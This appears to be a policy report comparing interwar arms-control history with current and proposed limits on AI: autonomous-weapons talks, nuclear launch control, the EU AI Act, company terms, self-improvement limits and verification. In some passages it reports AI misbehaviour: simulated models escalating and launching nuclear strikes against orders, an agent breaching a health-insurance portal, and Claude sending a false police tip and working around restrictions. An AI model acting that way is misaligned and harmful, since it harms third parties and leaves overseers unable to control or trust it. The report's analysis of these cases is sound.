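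Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans usually survive war better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Gas, submarines and bombing all fit this pattern. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that banning submarines and aircraft entirely might have worked better than limiting their use.

France and other powers rejected Britain's 1921 offer to scrap all submarines, which casts doubt on that suggestion. Governments accept complete bans more readily when they can do without the weapon, so such bans probably succeed partly because of which weapons they cover. Complicated rules can also work in peacetime, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union showed, but those treaties involved only two parties and did not have to govern conduct in battle.

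Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits are harder to keep when forces can break them by accident, and cite the German bombs that fell on London in August 1940. Their argument is sensible, but their example is weaker than they suggest because Churchill was already considering a raid on Berlin.

Scharre and Lamberth also think that a rule's legal status has little effect on whether states obey it, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. This seems to contradict Morrow's result on joint ratification, but Scharre and Lamberth compare binding agreements with informal ones across many kinds of weapon, while Morrow compares wars in which both sides had ratified a treaty with wars in which they had not. A treaty might strengthen a particular rule even if states obey some informal rules more consistently than some treaties.

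### Conditions that favour restraint

No single explanation covers all three cases. What a state gives up by obeying a limit explains the most, because it accounts for the American submarine campaign as well as the German one, and for much of the restraint over gas. It does not explain why the United States left its gas unused in 1945. Most of the accounts include some version of the following conditions, though support for each condition varies.

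- **Obeying costs the armed forces little that they think they need.** *Strong support.* The contrast between gas and submarines fits, and so does the longer history of weapons bans. Military culture affects what a service thinks it needs, but a crisis can change its mind quickly.
- **The enemy can reply in kind, and the government fears the reply.** *Strong support for gas, and good support in Morrow's 48 wars.* Bombing shows that the fear is not always enough.
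- **The rule draws a simple line that both sides understand in the same way.** *Moderate support.* The gas ban and several later bans fit, but governments tend to adopt the simplest bans for weapons they can spare.
- **A single crew or local commander cannot easily break the rule.** *Moderate support.* Morrow's results point this way, as does the tight control over gas. Accidents did the most harm when a government or service already wanted to escalate.
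- **Both enemies have formally accepted the rule.** *Disputed.* Morrow's statistics favour it, but Scharre and Lamberth find little effect from legal status, and the interwar cases point both ways.

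## Which limits on the use of AI exist or are proposed?

No treaty specifically limits the use of AI in war. In 2026 governments agreed on a non-binding description of autonomous weapons and of how the law applies to them. The United States and China have also said that humans should control nuclear launches. The binding limits on AI use are in the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, and in contracts between AI companies and their customers.

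| Limit | Whom it binds | Line drawn | Main exceptions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed elements on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Nobody; the text is not binding | The laws of war apply, and people exercise judgement and control | Attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing | Each state, over its own forces |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The two governments, politically | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None stated, but it does not mention warning or planning | Nobody |
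| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | A list of forbidden practices | Military and national security systems; some police work | National authorities, through fines |
| AI companies' usage terms | Customers who accept them | Varies by company and contract | Whatever the parties negotiate | The company |
| Limits on AI systems that do AI research | A few companies, by their own policies | No self-improvement without human approval, in the main proposal | Research that people supervise | The companies themselves |

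### The agreed elements on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The group had met formally for thirty days over three years, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting held the following week.

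The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended (United Nations transcript, 4 September). In 1932, the League's experts took the opposite approach to gas and defined the forbidden substances by their purpose.

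The exception, however, depends on how people use the system. It leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch explained that the target could be a group, such as a particular enemy formation. But if people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the description applies. It would therefore cover a drone sent to look for any tank in a valley, but not a missile fired at a ship that an officer has picked out.

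Most governments in the talks favour a *two-tier approach*, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, set out an upper tier that banned the use of autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also banned using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

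Under the lower tier, states would maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other autonomous weapons. They would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. They would also ensure that the system could not significantly change its mission without a person's involvement and that they could deactivate it in time.

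The final text was weaker than the December draft, which had told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch removed that paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. As in 1925, governments found it easier to agree about use than about manufacture.

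The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was also dropped despite wide support, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war.

The ICRC asked for two further limits in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted a ban on any autonomous weapon triggered by the presence of a person, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but an autonomous weapon might strike it in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians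 again. The ban on targeting people would be a simple rule, but it would rule out weapons that some armies want.

The requirement for human control survived, but states disagree about what it means. Turkey stated that the requirement does not mean constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Russia said that each state should decide the forms of control for itself. The elements do not require a human to approve each strike, and under either interpretation an army could send out a system that picks its own targets for hours, provided that people had set suitable limits beforehand.

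### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Every decision needed consensus, and the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Governments had arrived with very different proposals, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the result.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
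| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

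The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The experts will write the instrument and then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They too must work by consensus, so a single government can block that recommendation.

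The United States argued for a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It still supported some further work, and in September it asked for more meeting time, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law.

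Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

China has kept more freedom of action. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2022 it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies want a weapon they cannot switch off, so such a ban would restrict China little.

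The states seeking a treaty thought ten years of discussion were enough. Austria said another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes, and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the elements at the last minute. Panama suggested cutting the expert group's meetings to five days a year if the parties would not negotiate. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Jurist).

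Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The large military powers did not join the majority. The United States and Russia voted against, as did Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and China abstained.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one with willing states, but its rules would bind few of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks for similar reasons. If the supporters stay, they must accept whatever wording the United States and Russia will tolerate.

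Campaigners called the November mandate "watered-down", while Switzerland described it as a significant step forward. It goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. But the parties postponed deciding whether any of this will be law, the question that had divided them.

### Human control of nuclear launches

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. This ruled out a system that decides on a launch by itself. As far as anyone knows, neither government wanted such a system, so the promise required no change in their forces.

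The statement does not define human control or mention the work that leads up to a decision, such as detecting missiles, judging whether a warning is real and listing the options. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning formally controls the decision but may depend heavily on the system. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States had partly addressed this work by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

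Armed forces are bringing AI closer to the nuclear chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to link sensors and commanders across all the services, using AI to sort and analyse the information. One of the programme's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This is compatible with the 2024 statement, since a person would still give the order.

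The same paper summarises experiments that help to explain why people want such a rule. In one, researchers asked five language models to act as national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts to some degree, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later simulation with twelve models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. The experiments used invented crises and general-purpose models several generations older than those of late 2026. The results are a reason not to hand over the decision, but they provide little evidence about a system built to analyse radar data.

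No treaty has followed the Lima statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The United States and China share a promise about who decides on a launch, but no treaty now caps how many warheads they or Russia may deploy.

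### The European Union's forbidden practices

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding limits on use. Since 2 February 2025 its Article 5 has forbidden a list of practices anywhere in the EU, whether the supplier is European or foreign. They include:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties;
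- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in schools;
- identifying people in public places by face or other bodily features, in real time, for the police.

Several of these limits depend closely on how a system is deployed. For example, an employer may not use software to read the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. A market research firm may use the same software on volunteers, though it must meet other requirements.

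The rule on face recognition has the longest list of exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing people, to act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency the police may start without it and apply within 24 hours. National authorities enforce Article 5, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

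The newest limit is the EU AI Act's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban through an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Governments thus agreed to forbid a practice with few defenders while delaying rules that would cost many businesses money. The ban comes close to forbidding a type of product when an app is sold only for this purpose, but it works more like a limit on use for a general image generator, which can also retouch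 holiday pictures.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 5 therefore does not restrict a European army's use of autonomous weapons, and the strongest existing limits on the use of AI do not cover warfare, the field that interwar governments most wanted to regulate.

### Company terms and the dispute with the Pentagon

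AI companies also limit how their models may be used through their terms of supply. These terms bind customers only by contract, and a company can change them much faster than governments can amend a treaty. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

In early 2026 such terms led to an open conflict between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The department was using Claude and wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department answered that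 it did not intend to use the model in either way, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

Neither side gave way, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

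OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February. It listed similar limits, on domestic mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, but accepted the department's language about lawful purposes. The wording OpenAI published banned directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

The difference matters because American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review by senior officials before the services developed or fielded certain systems. A limit that refers to this policy loosens whenever the department loosens the policy. Anthropic's limit would not have changed with the policy, but it covered only Anthropic's models, and the department found another supplier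 within a day. The department's objection also has some merit, since voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for its army but have no such power over a supplier.

### AI systems that do AI research

The limits described so far protect people outside the organisation that uses the AI. Other proposals would limit how AI developers use models inside their own companies, often before release. Developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments. If these systems did most of the research by themselves, each generation might build a stronger successor faster than people could check it.

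In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This included creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The rule would apply to every developer in every country, but the statement had no legal force. It is also unclear whether the rule limits what a system can do or how it is used, because "be able to" describes a capability but the exception depends on human approval.

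Some companies have set limits for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined a "critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model would reach that level if it could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it let the company make one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At that point, OpenAI said, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company wrote the threshold, measures its own progress against it and can revise it.

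So far, laws have required AI developers to disclose information rather than limit how they use AI. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and to send summaries of these assessments to a state office. It does not forbid any kind of research.

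A stricter rule would have to distinguish an AI system that assists a researcher from one that replaces the researcher. A ban on all AI assistance would stop work that is now routine in every leading company. Requiring a person to approve each new training run would disrupt much less work, but the approval might become a formality if the person could no longer understand the reasons for the run.

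### Why some advocates prefer limits on compute or capability

Compute limits instead restrict what a developer may build, before anyone knows how it will be used. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears human extinction from advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would forbid using more than 10²⁴ operations to train any model. Existing law is much milder. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which gives the developer extra duties but does not stop the training.

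Advocates favour capping compute because advanced chips are physical and expensive, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. The main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3 × 10²³ in two years. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would rule out that model now but allow it then. To hold capability steady, a treaty would have to keep lowering the cap, and every reduction would need agreement.

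OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would limit AI capability directly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. These limits most resemble the type limits of the 1930s. They would bind the companies that joined, and the proposal is too new to have an agreed enforcer.

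A limit on AI capability needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. Both companies sell AI models, so each has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts.

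The choice between these limits depends partly on what people fear. A rule on use makes sense if the owner of an AI system decides what it does. This is a reasonable assumption for face recognition or a nudification app, where the danger comes from the person using it. A cap on compute would suit these cases poorly because small models can do the damage. People who fear that a very capable system might escape its owner's control see little value in a rule addressed to the owner. They want to stop or delay such a system by limiting compute or capability.

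Governments have another reason to prefer limits on use. The United States and China could promise human control of nuclear launches without giving up any chips or models, but limits on compute or capability would require both to forgo something they are competing to build.

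## Can outsiders check how an AI system is being used?

A government gives up less by promising to limit how it uses AI than by accepting a limit on chips, but its rivals find the promise much harder to check. Two studies set out in detail what checks might be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted its own treaty and so has an interest in showing that governments could verify one. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, interviewed 18 specialists. Both studies assume that a state might spend heavily on cheating.

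Baker and colleagues start from a party that declares what it does with its chips. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

- The party really ran the models, data and code that it declared.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The party did no other large-scale work on the chips it declared.
- The party has no large hidden stock of chips.

A rule on how AI is used can require all four checks, while a cap on chips requires only the last, because the cap applies whatever the chips are used for.

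### Counting chips and data centres

Satellite images can show a large data centre under construction, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction hold AI chips.

One proposal is to track the chips that AI systems run on. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each new one at the factory and track it to its data centre. There they could count the chips, check their identity numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removed them. This needs no new technology and could begin within a year if governments admitted the inspectors. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to trace because nobody has kept a central register of them.

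Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would exchange timed signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each one. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take at least two years, partly because existing chips may not adequately protect the secret key that identifies them.

Nuclear inspections show that outsiders can miss hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early inspection system concentrated on the facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite these inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and it has had no known major failure since. Stolen AI chips would also be hard to find, because from a distance they look like other computer equipment.

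Even a perfect count would show only what a state could do with its chips, not what it was doing with them.

### Telling training from everyday running

Training a model and running a finished one, which engineers call *inference*, place different loads on the chips. A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, some of the best models could run on about ten chips. Sensors that measure electrical power or data traffic might therefore distinguish training from inference without revealing any code, a method called *workload classification*.

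Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise training as inference at an affordable cost. In one of the two remedies they suggest, inspectors would read the code once while recording the chips' power use and network traffic during approved work. Afterwards they would monitor only those measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

The second remedy restricts the wiring between chips. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text going into and out of a model but not the far larger updates that chips share during training. Inspectors could check the cables without learning what the chips were computing. But the restriction would hamper work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could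 defeat it.

Researchers are still gathering the basic measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that Nvidia chips drew during training, inference and non-AI work. In some episodes, training was hidden inside work declared as inference.

These methods suit a rule against large training runs. They can't show what a running model is working on, because a question about a vaccine and a question about a pathogen put much the same load on a chip. Baker and colleagues call the distinction between training and inference "too coarse-grained" for most of the rules they considered. The distinction is also becoming less clear as developers use models to generate training data for other models.

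### Examining the work itself

To learn what a model is being used for, a person or a program has to examine its inputs and outputs. In one method, the operator would keep records of its models, prompts and answers, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Random choices and rounding errors can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt, but Baker and colleagues found a way to remove each of the six sources of variation they identified.

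Keeping the records is harder because of secrecy. Prompts may contain medical data or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, letting large customers store their own and exempting small ones. Storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model.

Rerunning declared work can't reveal work that the operator left out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timestamp and a *hash* for all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to produce declared work that matched the recorded codes. Inspectors would then know that the records were complete, but would still have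 to judge whether the work was allowed.

Scher and Thiergart also propose an automatic filter. One country would write a program to read every prompt and answer in another country's data centre and report only "permitted" or "not permitted". They estimate that the filter would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. It could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably involve many requests, and confirming even one would have grave consequences.

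The filter would work better for some rules than for others. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on all cybersecurity work to be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive cyber operations. A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the same flaw in a program, so a filter enforcing the narrower ban would have to distinguish between their purposes. The League's experts on gas faced the same problem in 1932. Banning all cybersecurity work avoids the problem, but it also prevents defenders from using the model for that work.

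The filter also has to cover every copy of the model. A model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file that people can copy. Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights in a few data centres secure enough to stop even the operator's own government from removing them. That can't work once a model's weights are public. If a model can run on consumer hardware, they think it is probably infeasible to supervise every machine that might run it.

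A simpler alternative is to let inspectors read the code whenever they wish. This requires little new technology but exposes a developer's most valuable secrets. To reduce the risk of leaks, inspectors could live on site with limited contact with their own country, but they might still struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had read. The code can show inspectors which model and safeguards an operator uses, but not what people will later ask the model.

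The technical methods for checking how AI is used are least developed for the uses that most concern armies. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, but they acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Only two of their six approaches might extend to small-scale use: security features built into the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Neither is ready, because researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and the strongest interception devices would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around each chip.

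### Witnesses and public evidence

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware, so governments could start with them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google more than 1,200 to Gemini. Any contributor to a forbidden training project of that size might reveal it. But a forbidden use of a finished model might involve only a handful of people, and Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would be reliable in that case. The number of potential witnesses will also fall if AI systems take over more of the work.

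Public evidence includes news reports, social media and the visible effects of AI on a country's economy, science or armed forces. These effects may appear only after the harm is done, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether AI caused them. Testing a company's public chatbot does not reveal how the company uses its unreleased models. Scher and Thiergart name AI development and cyber operations as two important uses that outsiders may find hard to detect. The proposed rule against AI systems improving themselves without human approval would therefore be among the hardest to check from outside.

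### Human approval on the battlefield

A missile can leave the same wreckage whether an officer aimed it or it selected its own target. A doctor treating gas injuries can see evidence that gas was used, but an investigator at a bomb site would have no physical sign that anyone had broken a rule requiring a person to choose the target. Lamberth and Scharre point out that rivals may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the software that interprets the sensor data.

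Inspecting the software in advance helps only a little, because its owner could change it after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor a weapon's software continuously and report any change. But an army might improve its software just before a war for ordinary reasons, and the alert could convince its rivals that it was breaking the agreement. Manufacturers could instead build the permitted code permanently into the hardware. This would restore some of the physical delay that slowed countries that broke out of the naval treaties, but armies could no longer correct faults quickly.

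Governments could also choose rules that rivals can observe. A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones, but it would limit a type of weapon rather than how weapons are used, and armies would have to give up much more. Navies could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Neither idea helps with nuclear weapons, since Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. The American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of launches therefore depends on each government's word and on whatever the other's spies can learn.

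Records made at the time of a strike could supply some of the missing evidence. A control system could store the target it proposed, the information the operator saw and the time of approval. No army would give its enemy readable records during a war, but armies could place them in *cryptographic escrow*. Scher and Thiergart describe this method, in which a state hands over encrypted information immediately and unlocks selected parts later. An investigator could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the record after a disputed attack.

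Escrow could not prove that the record was true when the army encrypted it, or that the army had recorded every strike. A record of approval also would not show whether the officer had enough time and information to judge the target. Any investigation would begin after people had died, and would require the accused government to agree to unlock the record. The government could refuse by saying, often truthfully, that the record would expose its sensors and tactics. Strike logs may therefore be more useful to an army's own commanders and courts, who can demand the whole record, than to its enemies.

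Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, and on the kinds of target it attacks, would leave more evidence than a requirement for approval. If a state had declared such limits beforehand, investigators could compare them with the time and place of each attack.

### Two incidents that took months to surface

Two incidents in 2026 tested detection under easier conditions, because the developers ran the AI systems themselves and had no treaty violation to conceal. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

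In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

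The Philadelphia police had the tip, but it had been marked as spam. They had little reason to suspect an AI system, because a false tip from a machine looks much like one from a person. They depended on Anthropic to find out what its model had done and tell them. A government that had deliberately broken an agreement would have strong reason not to disclose it.

Both incidents were unintended, so the delays do not show how long deliberate cheating could go undetected. Inspectors looking for a particular breach might also have found it sooner than a company that was not expecting one. Still, two or three months is a long time for a breach of a limit on use to go unnoticed, since Germany took less time than that in 1939 to drop the prize rules for enemy merchant ships.

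### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since given outside evaluators a closer view. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

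OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Private evidence can change an outside reviewer's judgment of how well a company monitors its AI systems. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think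 the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The comparison with bank examiners makes these arrangements look stronger than they are, because bank examiners have legal powers and the AI companies admitted their evaluators voluntarily. A rival government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company. An evaluator at the developer's offices would also see little of what an army did with a model on its own classified computers. The arrangements are better suited to checking how a company uses its own models, including for AI research, one of the hardest uses for outsiders to detect.

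### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often refuse inspection even when they would like an agreement. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in an arms race or a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree on a verified limit.

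*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this argument to AI and illustrates it with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They disagreed about other things too, but inspection mattered because it could be used for spying as well as reassurance. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

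Daley places AI computing between two older cases, missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter a factory that holds legitimate secrets. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but one building may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

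How much an inspector must see depends on the rule.

| What the rule limits | Evidence an inspector needs | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Registers and counts | Size and location of a country's computing capacity |
| Large training runs | Measurements of power and data traffic, or records of the work | A developer's schedule and methods |
| The tasks a model performs | Prompts and answers | Customers' data and state secrets |
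| Strikes without human approval | Strike records and weapon software | Sensors, tactics and weaknesses |

For the last two rules, the evidence of compliance is the very information being kept secret. In the nuclear study, Baker is more hopeful than Daley about the problem of secrecy, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a list of bases is more like a count of chips than a record of what people ask a model to do.

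The main technical answer, described by Baker and colleagues, is to have secured computers examine a party's models and data and give the inspector only a yes or no. This requires what Daley calls *filterability*, meaning that the inspected party can check what information leaves the building and that the answer reveals as little as possible beyond compliance. He considers it unproven against a hostile state. Even brief answers might reveal how fast a developer was working if they were collected over months and combined with satellite images and hiring records.

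Better analysis may therefore make agreement harder. If an inspecting state can infer more from the same data, the inspected state will want to hand over less. The inspecting state is then less certain and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of a treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand checks that the other side will never accept. Daley adds that how much doubt to tolerate is a political judgment that no instrument can settle.

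Governments could ease the problem by keeping routine access narrow and widening it only when they had grounds for suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive inspection. In an extreme case, the inspecting side could demand that the other switch off some of its chips during the investigation. That might work for a suspicious data centre in peacetime, but an army accused of letting its drones attack without approval would be unlikely to ground them during a war.

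## Which AI limits resemble the gas ban, and which the submarine rules?

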